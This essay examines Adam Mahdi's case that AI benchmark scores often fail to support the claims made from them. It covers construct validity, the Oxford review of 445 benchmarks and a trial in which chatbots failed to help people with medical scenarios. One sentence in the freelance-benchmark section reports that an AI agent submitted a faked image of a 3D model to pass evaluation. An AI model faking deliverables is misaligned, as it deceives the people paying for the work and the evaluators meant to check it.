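# Adam Mahdi's public case for a more rigorous science of AI evaluation

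## Who Adam Mahdi is and what he argues

Adam Mahdi is an associate professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, a department of the University of Oxford. He argues that the test scores people cite for artificial intelligence (AI) systems are often weak evidence of what those systems can do, or of how safe they are once the public uses them. His argument concerns large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text, such as the models behind ChatGPT and other chatbots. It rests mainly on two studies he helped lead: a review of 445 tests of LLMs, and a trial in which nearly 1,300 people in Britain worked through medical scenarios, some with a chatbot's help.

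Mahdi has a doctorate in applied mathematics from the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona. He worked at North Carolina State University and at Oxford's Institute of Biomedical Engineering before joining the Oxford Internet Institute in 2021. An older profile from the institute gives his field as digital health and describes a COVID-19 database he set up in 2020 with a group of 15 researchers. The current profile, the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dr Adam Mahdi*, lists LLM evaluation, AI safety and human–AI interaction instead. He now heads the Reasoning with Machines Lab. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Reasoning with Machines AI Lab*, its members study how to assess what AI systems can do, how the systems interact with people, and how they work internally. His public statements address the first two questions, and his years in health research probably explain why he so often uses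 medicine as an example.

### Benchmarks and construct validity

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to measure and compare AI models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), the review of 445 benchmarks, distinguishes the task and the scoring rule from the phenomenon, which is the ability or property the benchmark is meant to measure. In GSM8K, a well-known set of grade-school maths word problems, the task is to answer the problems, the scoring rule is an exact match with the stored answer, and the phenomenon is "multi-step mathematical reasoning". Anyone can run the task and apply the rule, but the phenomenon is abstract, so somebody has to make the case that the score measures it.

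Construct validity is the degree to which a test score is evidence about the phenomenon the test is meant to measure. The term comes from psychology, where Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote about it in 1955. Psychologists needed the concept because nobody can observe a trait like extroversion directly.

*When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, an opinion article that Mahdi co-wrote with Bean, Hafner and colleagues for the AI news site Transformer, explains construct validity with puzzle games. LinkedIn ranks players of its games by how fast they finish, and tells some of them that they are "smarter than 95% of CEOs". The times are accurate, but somebody who plays sudoku every day will beat a cleverer person who never does, so a fast time is good evidence of speed at sudoku but poor evidence of intelligence. Construct validity therefore depends on the claim the score is used to support,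 and a test that is sound for a modest claim can be useless for a more ambitious one.

Two narrower terms are ecological validity, the degree to which test conditions resemble the setting in which people will use the system, and convergent validity, the degree to which a test's scores agree with scores on other tests of similar phenomena. Such agreement only helps if the other tests are valid. Two sudoku sites, for example, would rank the same players in much the same order, but neither would have measured intelligence.

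### The public statements in order

Mahdi made his medical argument first. In May 2025, when the trial was out as a preprint (a paper posted before journal publication), he spoke to the news site TechCrunch. Tech Edition's *Oxford study warns about relying on chatbots for medical guidance* summarizes his position at the time. He argued that people left out details the chatbots needed, that the answers mixed useful and misleading advice, and that the usual evaluations didn't reflect how untidy conversations with real people are. He already wanted developers to test chatbots in real conditions, as they would a new medicine, before the public relied on them.

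The general argument about benchmarks followed on 4 November 2025, with the Oxford Internet Institute's press release on the review, *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025). Mahdi's comments there are mild. He praises large-scale collaboration and says the team has started on one of the most basic gaps in AI evaluation by "bringing together leading AI labs". These labs are groups at universities, research institutes and non-profits, and none of the big chatbot companies appears among the paper's affiliations. He was blunter with NBC News, as relayed in Gizmodo's *AI Capabilities May Be Overhyped on Bogus Benchmarks, Study Finds*. He grants that a first grader who says two plus five is seven has the right answer, but on whether being able to add shows that a child has mastered mathematical reasoning, he says, "Perhaps, but I think the answer is very likely no."

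The Transformer article dates from about the same time, late 2025, since its writers call the review recent and list it as a paper for that year's NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference held in December. It is the fullest statement for general readers with Mahdi's name on it, and the most hopeful. Most of the benchmarks in the review fell short of best practice in some way, which Bean and colleagues admit "sounds terrible", but they are "optimistic that it can be addressed". They explain that ten years ago evaluators measured things like accuracy at reading handwritten digits, where everybody agrees on what counts as correct. Now evaluators are trying to measure "reasoning" and "harmlessness", and their methods have not caught up. The article's eight remedies are mostly standard scientific practice, such as defining the thing being measured and reporting uncertainty. The four writers are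 less hopeful about preventing contamination, the presence of test questions or close relatives of them in a model's training data. They call it "basically inevitable at this point", which leaves evaluators to detect it and work around it.

Nature Medicine published the trial on 9 February 2026, and Mahdi combined the two arguments in a press release he co-wrote, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026). He said the gap between benchmark scores and real-world performance "should be a wake-up call for ...". He cited the benchmark review as showing that many evaluations "fail to measure what they claim to measure", and the trial as showing why that matters. A day later, the University of Oxford repeated his statement in a release with the same headline (University of Oxford, 2026). The two releases give the paper different titles, so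 readers could mistake one trial for two. Mahdi also gave the BBC an interview that month.

Two longer news reports add some colour. In Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, from early 2026, he says that the models were already so accurate on medical facts that more knowledge would hardly have helped: "The problem was interaction with people." He plans further studies in other languages and over longer periods. Asked what should happen next, he starts with the tests themselves. "The first step is to fix the measuring problem." The New York Times also spoke to him, for an article reprinted as The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) on 11 March. There he explains why he distrusted clean, exam-style questions as a guide to how chatbots would do with patients: "Medicine is messy, is incomplete; it's stochastic." (Stochastic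 means partly governed by chance.)

No later interview, talk, or evidence given to a parliament or regulator is easy to find, although he says regulators, among others, should wake up.

### Whose words are whose

Mahdi's solo quotations are a few sentences each. Most of the detail comes from texts he signed with others, and most of the harshest phrases come from other people. Two of the strongest lines are on the website of a separate lab at the institute, run by Luc Rocher, a co-author of both studies. One is in the lab's summary of the trial, Bean, Payne and colleagues' *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), and the other is in its summary of the benchmark review, which the lab lists as Bean, Hafner and colleagues' *Measuring what matters* (2025).

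| Phrase | Whose words | Where |
|---|---|---|
| "fail to measure what they claim to measure" | Mahdi alone | Release of February 2026, Bean and colleagues |
| "We haven't been measuring what matters" | Mahdi alone | Science News |
| "optimistic that it can be addressed" | Mahdi with Andrew Bean, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Ryan Othniel Kearns | Transformer article, Bean and colleagues |
| "fixable" | An unsigned press release, which credits the view to the review's authors as a group | Release of November 2025, Oxford Internet Institute |
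| "ready for deployment in direct patient care" (said of none of the models) | The trial's eleven authors | The Star and Science News |
| "Benchmarks underpin nearly all claims about advances in AI" | Bean, lead author of both studies | Release of November 2025, Oxford Internet Institute |
| "AI just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician" | Rebecca Payne, the trial's lead doctor | Release of February 2026, Bean and colleagues |
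| "terrible doctors" | Rocher's lab | Summary of the trial, Bean and colleagues |
| "a scientific crisis in AI evaluations" | Rocher's lab, as a question | Summary of the review, Bean and colleagues |
| "Ph.D.-level intelligence" | The reporter | Gizmodo |

The Gizmodo article is the easiest source to misread. The reporter opens by mocking stories about AI with "Ph.D.-level intelligence" and a few paragraphs later quotes Mahdi on first graders, so a hurried reader could attribute both remarks to Mahdi. The reporter also calls Mahdi a lead author of the review, but the institute names Bean as lead author and Mahdi and Rocher as senior authors. The headline uses the word "bogus", which is much stronger than anything in the paper. Bean and colleagues examine GSM8K as an example and conclude that it is "a generally valid benchmark" for grade-school maths questions. They object to treating the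 score as a measure of logical reasoning in general, an objection close to Mahdi's point about the first grader.

### The argument in premises

Mahdi has not laid the argument out formally in any of these statements. Put in order, they come to this:

1. People use benchmark scores to justify claims about what LLMs can do and how safe they are.
2. Many benchmarks do not establish that they measure what their makers say they measure.
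3. The results a model gets when tested alone do not predict the results people get when they use it.
4. So decisions that depend on such claims need measures with good construct validity, and tests with people.

Few people would dispute the first premise. The second rests on the benchmark review, and because it is only about "many" benchmarks, a handful of excellent ones would not refute it. But the review covers papers from six leading academic conferences, and Bean and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out benchmarks that companies release without formal peer review, as well as those published in specialised venues. Some of the scores that companies advertise may therefore come from tests the reviewers never looked at, which could be better or worse than those in the sample.

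The third premise is the boldest as worded and has the narrowest support. It rests on one trial, in one field, with three models that were current in late 2024. The models named the right condition about 95% of the time when researchers gave them the full scenario, while people using the models named it about 35% of the time. A single result cannot show that solo scores never predict how users will fare. Mahdi's argument needs only the weaker claim that the gap can be that large and nobody can tell its size in advance from the solo score. If that is true, testing with people is necessary.

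Premises 2 and 3 are also more independent than the February statement suggests. Mahdi presents the trial as showing why it matters that benchmarks fail to measure what they claim to. But he also told Science News that "AI has the medical knowledge", which is roughly what a medical exam is supposed to measure. So on his own account, the exam-style score was decent evidence that the models knew medicine, but poor evidence that they would help a worried person at home decide whether to call an ambulance. The trial counts against a benchmark's construct validity only if someone uses the score as evidence that the models would give that help. People do use scores this way, and the November release warns against reading "doctor-level expertise" into good marks on multiple-choice medical exams.

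A sceptic could therefore accept the second or third premise without the other, and each supports only half of the conclusion. If only the second is true, the remedy is better benchmarks, without any need for studies with volunteers. If only the third is true, developers can keep the existing benchmarks as long as they also measure what people achieve with the system. The third premise also applies less to AI agents that carry out long tasks with little human involvement, because testing the model alone is close to how such agents are used.

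Mahdi does not want to abandon benchmarks. In his February statement, he said that standardised tests "alone" cannot establish whether these systems are safe for public use, and the review he helped to lead ends with a checklist for building better benchmarks.

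## Why a high benchmark score may not support the claim made from it

In their review of 445 benchmarks, Bean and colleagues trace the steps from the phenomenon being measured to the task, the metric (the scoring rule), and the claim based on the score. A flaw at any step can leave the claim unsupported, even when the score is accurate.

### Where the chain can break

The usual problem with the phenomenon is vagueness. People mean different things by "harmlessness", and unless the makers of a benchmark say which meaning they have in mind, readers can't tell what a score of 90% measures. The makers of 61.2% of the benchmarks also describe a phenomenon with several parts, such as "agentic capabilities", which can include working out what a user wants and producing correctly structured output. A single overall score doesn't show which part a model is bad at.

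A benchmark's task can fail to support the claim because its questions are only a sample of the possible ones. AIME, for example, is a maths exam that students sit without a calculator, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A good AIME score would not predict how well an LLM handles larger numbers. Tasks can also require skills that nobody meant to test, which are called confounders. In 21.1% of the benchmarks, an obvious candidate is the ability to answer in a structured format such as JSON, which programs use to exchange data. A model that is bad at JSON can score poorly on these benchmarks even if it has the skill they are meant to test.

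Contamination is another problem with tasks, since a model trained on the questions may recall the answers without working them out. More subtly, when a field spends years trying to raise its scores on one popular benchmark, its methods come to suit that benchmark in particular, even if no questions leak.

Of the benchmarks, 81.3% score answers at least partly by exact matching, and 40.7% use no other method. Exact matching is cheap and objective, but it can mark a correct answer wrong because of its form, and its accuracy depends on the stored answers being right. An LLM judge does at least some of the scoring in 17.1% of the benchmarks, which adds the judge's own mistakes.

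For each paper in the review, the reviewers recorded whether the claims stayed within the paper's own definition of the phenomenon being measured. They answered yes 435 times and no 18 times, a result that Mahdi and his co-authors have not publicised. So by their own definitions, benchmark makers rarely overclaim. Much of the exaggeration probably comes later, when companies, journalists and readers use the scores to support broader claims.

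### How far to trust the review's figures

The researchers started with 46,114 papers from six conferences, three in machine learning (2018 to 2024) and three in language processing (2020 to 2024). A keyword search cut these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened those and kept 522, which 29 expert reviewers narrowed to 445. To check the model's screening, the researchers sorted 50 random papers by hand. The model had kept eight of the nine that belonged in the review, which is reassuring, though nine is a small sample.

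Each paper had one main reviewer. For a random 46 papers, a second reviewer answered the same questions independently, and on average the two gave the same answer 68.1% of the time. Some of that is luck, since two people who flip coins over a yes-or-no question will agree half the time. A statistic called the Brennan–Prediger kappa corrects for this. If P is the share of papers on which the reviewers agree and k is the number of possible answers, then

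kappa = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 is what random answers would produce. The average was 0.524, which Bean and colleagues call moderate. Agreement varied a lot between questions, and some of the most important results come from the questions where it was lowest.

| What the reviewers recorded | Result | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper defines its phenomenon | 78.2% | 53.7% | 0.073 |
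| The benchmark uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% | 31.7% | 0.146 |
| The paper gives evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% | 53.7% | 0.305 |
| The paper compares models with people | 32.4% | 80.5% | 0.610 |
| The claims fit the paper's own definition | 435 yes, 18 no | 92.7% | 0.854 |
| The paper uses statistical tests or uncertainty estimates | 16.0% | not given | not given |

Pairs of experts agreed on whether a paper defines its phenomenon hardly more often than they would have by chance, though it sounds like the easiest question on the list. The real-world figure is also unreliable. The reviewers credited fewer than 10% of the benchmarks with complete real-world tasks, such as writing a correct database query, but in answer to a different question they classed 119 benchmarks as realistic in themselves. The 16.0% figure is probably more reliable, because it's fairly easy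 to see whether a paper has error bars.

The figures also describe only what papers report, since nobody reran the benchmarks. A test may be good even if its paper never argues for its validity, or bad despite a persuasive argument. The review therefore supports the claim that many benchmark makers haven't shown that their tests measure what the makers say they do. Mahdi made a stronger claim in February 2026, that many evaluations "fail to measure what they claim to measure".

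The finding that nearly every paper had a weakness somewhere is less damning than it sounds. If half of all benchmarks met each of five unrelated standards, only about 3% would meet all five. The sample also leaves out many company tests and ends in 2024, so it is a poor guide to the newest scores in a product announcement.

### What "about half" refers to

In the Transformer article, Bean and colleagues write that "about half of papers didn't provide a clear definition" of what they meant to measure. The Oxford Internet Institute says nearly the same in its press release. The paper itself, however, reports that 78.2% of the benchmarks came with a definition, and that 52.2% of those definitions were widely agreed and 47.8% contested. So about 41% of all the benchmarks had an agreed definition, 37% had a contested one, and 22% had none.

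The "half" seems to come from the 47.8%, but a contested definition can still be clear. A paper can define harmlessness precisely while other researchers prefer a different definition, and the Transformer article advises authors to define such terms even when there is no consensus. It would have been more accurate to say that about two in five had an agreed definition and about one in five had none. Even those fractions are rough. The paper's appendix counts 225 contested phenomena and 203 agreed ones, which makes the contested group larger, and the reviewers disagreed about definitions too often for any of these percentages to be reported to a decimal place.

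### The eight recommendations

Two of the eight recommendations are that benchmark makers define the phenomenon they want to measure, including what the definition leaves out, and that they measure only that phenomenon. The second is harder to follow. If a task requires answers in JSON, for example, the makers can test JSON formatting separately and adjust the scores for it, or let a model try again when only the format was wrong.

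Three more recommendations concern a benchmark's questions. The questions should be a representative sample, and some should come in several wordings, because LLMs can get a question wrong after a change that most people would hardly notice. Anyone who reuses an older dataset should say so and compare results on the old and new versions. To prepare for contamination, benchmark makers should keep some questions private and check whether the questions' source material appears in common training data.

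The rest concern the results: report the uncertainty, study the errors, and explain why the score is evidence about the phenomenon. Studying the errors is probably the most direct check on validity. If models fail a reasoning test because they reason badly, the test is working, but if they fail because they get the answer format wrong, the test needs fixing. Bean and colleagues don't expect every benchmark to meet every item on their checklist, since some are expensive. They ask benchmark makers to publish their checklist answers and explain any items they skipped.

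### When a three-point lead is chance

Suppose model A gets 164 of 200 questions right (82%), and model B gets 170 right out of a different 200 (85%). The standard error of a score p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 2.7 points for A and 2.5 for B. The standard error of the difference between them is √(2.7² + 2.5²), or about 3.7 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so the interval for B's 3-point lead runs from about −4 to +10 points. B may well be better, but the data are also compatible with A being a few points ahead. Each model would have to answer nearly 1,200 questions before the interval around a 3-point lead excluded zero.

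Giving both models the same questions usually makes the comparison more precise. A question that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other, so much of the luck in drawing easy or hard questions cancels out, and only the questions on which the models differ affect the comparison. If B solves 10 that A misses, and A solves 4 that B misses, B's lead is still 3 points, but the interval narrows to between about −0.6 and +6.6. If B solves everything A does and six more, the interval runs from about 0.6 to 5.4 and excludes zero. Using the same questions doesn't narrow the interval if the two models' mistakes are unrelated.

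Even a benchmark with a million questions, and therefore a tiny confidence interval, could measure the wrong thing.

### GSM8K and the leap to "reasoning"

Bean and colleagues apply their checklist to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and it does fairly well. Its makers wrote the questions from scratch, had people check them, and reported standard deviations over several runs. They also said that the difficulty lies in reading comprehension and logical reasoning. Arithmetic is a possible confounder, because a model can set a problem up correctly and then make a multiplication error. The makers gave their own model a calculator but did not build one into the benchmark, so scores from different teams may not be comparable.

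GSM8K's weaknesses are contamination and the lack of an error analysis. The reviewers cite a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues in which models did significantly worse on a new set of similar questions, and they conclude that contamination has probably helped raise scores over the years. Gizmodo gives the impression that the Oxford team ran Zhang's test itself.

None of this contradicts the paper's judgement that GSM8K is generally valid for grade-school maths, and neither does Mahdi's first-grader analogy. His objection, like the paper's, is only to inferring "reasoning" from performance on school maths.

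The analogy undersells the test, since a GSM8K problem takes several steps and some careful reading. A better reason for caution is that no one can assume an LLM's abilities go together the way a child's do. Most children who can solve word problems can also do a range of related things, so a teacher can infer a good deal from a few correct answers.

A model may have an ability even when poor construct validity makes its benchmark score weak evidence for that ability. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lists important open problems in mathematics that AI agents have solved, including the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Those proofs are far better evidence that recent systems can reason mathematically than any score on school maths.

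### Scores that are too low

Some faults in benchmarks push scores up, as contamination does, but others push them down. The Oxford Internet Institute gives the example of a model that solves a logic puzzle but breaks a complicated formatting rule, and so looks worse than it is. The Gizmodo article's subheading, "They're dumber than you think and they might be cheating," therefore doesn't follow from the review.

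Faulty answer keys can do the same. Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physics, most of which a world expert could do in about a day or less. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with web search and programming tools, solved 49 of them. Its score was lower until the researchers took its apparent mistakes back to the physicists who had supplied the problems. Several turned out to be subtle errors in the physicists' own solutions, and Astra's answer was right in each of those cases. Rechecking apparent mistakes can only raise a score, but the answers were chosen to be hard to guess, so lucky matches are unlikely.

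Errors in a benchmark's answer key matter more as models improve. A few wrong entries hardly affect the score of a model that misses half the questions, but they can account for most of the supposed errors of a model that misses almost none.

The second-placed agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, solved 46. One of its failures had little to do with physics, because the agent kept hitting its output limit and gave no valid answer, though it solved the same problem in a separate run without web search. The gap between 49 and 46 is also a small lead, like those discussed above. Astra solved everything Opus did plus three more problems, but if the two were equally good, chance alone would give one of them all three a quarter of the time. Each agent attempted the set only once under each condition.

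Chandra and colleagues call their benchmark problems "turn-the-crank" problems, which extend a known result with known techniques. In their experience, current agents are much weaker at choosing interesting problems and at changing direction when a problem proves too hard. The score supports the claim that agents can do the calculations in physics research, but leaves open whether they could do the research itself.

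### Real freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that avoids many of the problems identified in the review. It consists of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. Professionals had already completed the projects, in a median time of 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare the AI agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The researchers keep 230 of the projects private to prevent contamination. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, although models were already doing very well on tests of knowledge and reasoning. That result strongly supports Mahdi's complaint.

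The record on the benchmark had risen to 16.1% by July 2026, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. It's hard to attribute a rise like that to memorised exam questions.

Some of the improvement may come from better set-ups, though. In the July round, a second agent inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for corrections. The top model, Claude Fable 5, could also spend up to $150 per project, while the others had $50. This matters to anyone comparing the models, though not to someone who just wants the work done.

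The name "Remote Labor Index" is also a bit broader than the set of projects in it. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that involves dealing with other people, and their projects cover 23 of the 64 categories on the freelance platform Upwork. So the 41.3% is a share of these projects, and AI may be able to do a quite different share of all remote work.

The July round also tested AI judges as a replacement for the human evaluators. 新智元 reports that the AI judges overrated GPT-5.5 by a factor of nearly three and Claude Opus 4.8 by about two and a half. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a faked image of a 3D model, and a judge could discover this only by opening and inspecting the 3D model itself. The AI judges did rank the AI models in roughly the right order.

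### What a flawed benchmark can still establish

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied why they drove progress anyway. The magazine's main success story is ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark on which an eight-layer neural network beat its rivals by a wide margin in 2012 and set off the boom in deep learning. For that, ImageNet only had to show which method was better at classifying images, not measure vision in general. A flawed test can still show which method is better if its flaws affect all the competitors about equally.

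Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at the research organisation Epoch AI, thinks people can also draw the modest conclusion that, barring outright cheating, a model that does well on a benchmark will do well on similar tasks. His colleague Tom Adamczewski replies that it's hard to say what counts as similar. Adamczewski admits that in 2020 he would have expected far larger economic effects from models that could answer half the questions on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems.

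Epoch has since tested AI on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the leading models scored 65% on average against the standards Epoch applies to people. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of general capabilities. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

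## Why he wants AI systems tested with the people who use them

Nearly all the tests described so far, even those built from real freelance jobs, measure what an AI system produces on its own. A person with stomach pain who asks a chatbot for advice has to describe the pain, make sense of the reply and decide what to do, and any of those steps can go wrong however accurately the model answers medical questions. Mahdi therefore wants human-interaction testing, which measures what people achieve when they use an AI system, and he cites the Nature Medicine trial as evidence.

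### The trial

The researchers recruited 1,298 people in Britain, selected to represent the adult population. Working with doctors, they wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed on the brain. They randomly assigned each participant to one of three LLMs (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) or to a control group. 404 Media's *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds* reports that participants had to make decisions about a scenario "as though they had encountered it at home". The control group could use whatever they normally would, and most used a search engine. According to The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients*, they could also use the National Health Service website and their own experience.

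Accounts differ on how many scenarios each person worked through. Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, which carries the publisher's press release, gives the number as ten. The summary by Bean and colleagues mentions only "a medical scenario". The percentages measure the same thing either way, but the number affects how precise they are.

The trial measured whether participants named a condition that fitted the scenario and whether they chose the right course of action, such as treating the problem at home, seeing a GP or calling an ambulance. A panel of doctors had settled the right answers in advance. The researchers also gave the full scenarios to the models without a participant involved.

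| Outcome | Model alone | People using a model | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% | over 40% among those who used search tools |
| Chose the right action | 56.3% | under 44.2% | chatbot users did no better |

Compared with the model alone, people using it scored about 60 points lower on naming the condition, but only about 12 points lower on choosing the action. Part of the reason is that the models alone chose the wrong action in 44% of cases, even when given the whole scenario. An ordinary test without users would have clearly shown this weakness. In the New York Times article that The Star reprinted, Danielle Bitterman, who studies patient–AI interactions at the hospital group Mass General Brigham, suggested that it arises because models train mainly on textbooks and case reports, and get much less exposure to the free-form decisions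 that doctors learn to make through experience. The drop is also smaller because it's easier to pick the right action by luck or common sense than to come up with "gallstones".

Mahdi told Science News that AI has the knowledge "but people struggle to get useful advice from it". That describes the result for conditions very well, but the result for actions less well, because the models' own errors were a large part of the problem there.

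Only a comparison with the control group can show whether the chatbots helped. If people without a chatbot had named the condition 15% of the time, 35% would have been a big improvement, despite the fall from 95%. But the chatbot users did no better than the control group on either outcome, and the control group didn't do especially well. The chatbot users did worse at naming conditions than the people who used search tools, and Mahdi told Science News that this difference was statistically meaningful. Bean and colleagues go further in their summary and write that "people are better off not using chatbots". That is a reasonable reading of the results for naming conditions. For choosing what to do, which matters more for safety, the reported results show only that the chatbots brought no benefit.

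### How a conversation goes wrong

Mahdi had expected chatbots to do worse with "messy" medicine than with exam questions. The researchers read about 30 of the conversations closely to find out what had gone wrong.

Users left out details that mattered. One participant reported severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, but said too little about where the pain was and how often it came. The model suggested indigestion, when the scenario described gallstones. Participants had been given the details, so the difficulty was knowing which ones mattered. Mahdi says people also tend to give information a little at a time, and partial information easily misleads the chatbots. The Star reports that about half the time the mistakes seemed to come from users. If that means half of the 30 conversations, which seems likely, the 95% interval is about 32% to 68%.

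Small changes in wording also changed the advice. The New York Times printed parts of two conversations about the brain haemorrhage. One participant told GPT-4o about a "terrible headache", a neck too stiff to look down, and light that hurt the eyes. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended painkillers, rest in a dark, quiet room, and seeing a professional if the symptoms persisted or got worse. A real patient who followed this advice might have died. Another participant also described a stiff neck and trouble with light, but said they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever" and asked what to do. GPT-4o told this person to go to the emergency room, because the cause could be meningitis or a bleed on the brain.

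"Very, very small words make very big differences," Bean said of the two conversations. But "suddenly" is important medical information, since a severe headache that arrives all at once is a classic sign of this kind of bleed. The participant who wrote "terrible" had left out perhaps the most useful fact in the scenario, so the example is as much about omission as about wording. GPT-4o still handled that conversation badly. It sent the participant to a dark room even though they had reported a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, symptoms it linked with meningitis in its advice to the other participant. Asking how the headache started might have been enough to get the missing fact.

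Chance may also have affected the advice, because an LLM can answer the same message differently each time. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* describes a test in which researchers entered the same cases into GPT-5 several times. In 42% of the cases, its recommendations were sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Two conversations therefore can't show whether the word "suddenly", the direct question or chance made the difference. Mahdi says nobody knows why the advice changed so much.

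The chatbots often mixed good and bad suggestions in one reply, and participants had trouble telling them apart. Some misunderstood or ignored the advice, according to Free Malaysia Today's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds*. Science News reports that people sometimes ignored correct diagnoses. A model with more medical knowledge would make fewer bad suggestions, but people could still ignore the good ones.

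Bean thinks that users shouldn't have to write the perfect question, and that chatbots should ask for the information they need, as doctors do. Flashman puts more of the responsibility on the public. In *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, written for the charity Patient Safety Learning in November 2026, Flashman argues that people need to learn how to use these tools. Lessons could well help people give fuller descriptions. They would help less with knowing which symptom matters, because learning that is a large part of a doctor's years of training.

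The Oxford team checked whether developers could find such failures without recruiting anyone. Bean and colleagues compared the results from real users with scores on multiple-choice medical questions and with simulations in which fake users talk to the chatbot. Neither predicted the failures. One likely reason is that real people often leave out relevant facts that simulated patients supply. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) similarly criticizes testing for starting after the patient's story has already been put in order.

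This negative result matters more to Mahdi's argument than the 60-point fall, because if a simulation could predict the gap, nobody would need volunteers. But the researchers tried it with only three models and ten scenarios, and a better simulation may still work.

### Invented patients and retired models

Ethan Goh, who leads a network at Stanford University that evaluates medical AI, objected in the same New York Times article that the participants were asking about made-up scenarios and might have talked to the chatbots differently about their own health.

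It's hard to say which way this skews the results. People in pain know where it hurts, can answer follow-up questions and have a strong reason to keep going. But they may also be frightened, and they have no written description to work from. The control group also worked from invented scenarios, so the comparison between the groups is distorted only if the set-up was harder for chatbot users than for searchers. That is possible, since a chatbot might ask about something the scenario didn't mention. Goh's point limits what the trial can show about real patients, even for the models of 2024. But it isn't an argument against user testing, because a more realistic user test would address it.

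OpenAI's reply was about the models. A spokesperson told the newspaper that the company had phased out the version used in the trial and that its current models are significantly better at health questions. The spokesperson cited internal data showing that many newer models are far less likely to hallucinate (state false things as fact) or to make errors in potentially urgent situations. Current ChatGPT models are also roughly six times more likely to ask a follow-up question.

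None of this contradicts the finding about the 2024 models, but it is a good reason not to quote 35% as the success rate of people who use a chatbot today. The lower error rates are a weak answer to the call for user testing, because they describe what the model writes, and the trial showed that people can do badly with a model that can produce the right answer. Better models could still help a good deal with choosing the action, where the old ones had far more room to improve. The figure on follow-up questions is more relevant, because such questions could fix the problem of missing details. But six times a low rate may still be low, and OpenAI would have to study people using the chatbot to find out whether the questions lead to better decisions.

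Newer models do fairly well at judging urgency when researchers test them alone. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave 60 written cases to six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models chose an acceptable level of urgency about 80% of the time. That figure isn't comparable with the 56% in the Oxford trial, because the cases are different and either of two levels counted as correct for 24 of the 60.

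The 60 cases came from *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, in which Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that OpenAI's health chatbot underrated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies, or 33 of 64 responses to variations on just four cases. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the basic versions of those four cases to their six models. In the original format, which requires a single-letter answer, the models underrated the urgency 17% of the time. When the cases were in a patient's words and the models could answer freely, the figure was 50%. All of those underrated answers recommended seeing a doctor the same day, which the scoring counted as less than an emergency. In 60% of the free answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the model asked the patient to check or report, but a test that ends after one message can't show what happens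 when the patient replies.

### Later studies with real patients

Google has since run a much larger study in which people described their own symptoms. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 American users of the Fitbit health app to one of five versions of a chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as consumer chatbots generally do, and the other four pressed the user for more information. The researchers counted a result as correct if the right diagnosis was among the chatbot's top five suggestions. Accuracy was about 28% higher on average in the four versions than in the user-led one, and each of them beat it. Versions that worked through the standard questions of a medical interview scored 77.5%, and versions that chose their own questions scored 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

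The study partly answers Goh's objection, and it's good evidence for Bean's view that chatbots should ask questions. It has weaknesses as a test of accuracy, because the right answers came from users' own reports of what a clinician had told them, and only 1,228 users supplied one. The user-led version ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now several generations old.

A bigger limitation for Mahdi's question is that the researchers scored the chatbot's list, not what users concluded from it, and every group used AI. The 77.5% can't be compared with the Oxford trial's 35%, which counts the participants' own answers. Breda and colleagues blur this difference when they cite the Oxford result as a fall in the AI's diagnostic accuracy, due largely to poor information from laypeople. That description leaves out the participants who received a correct diagnosis and ignored it.

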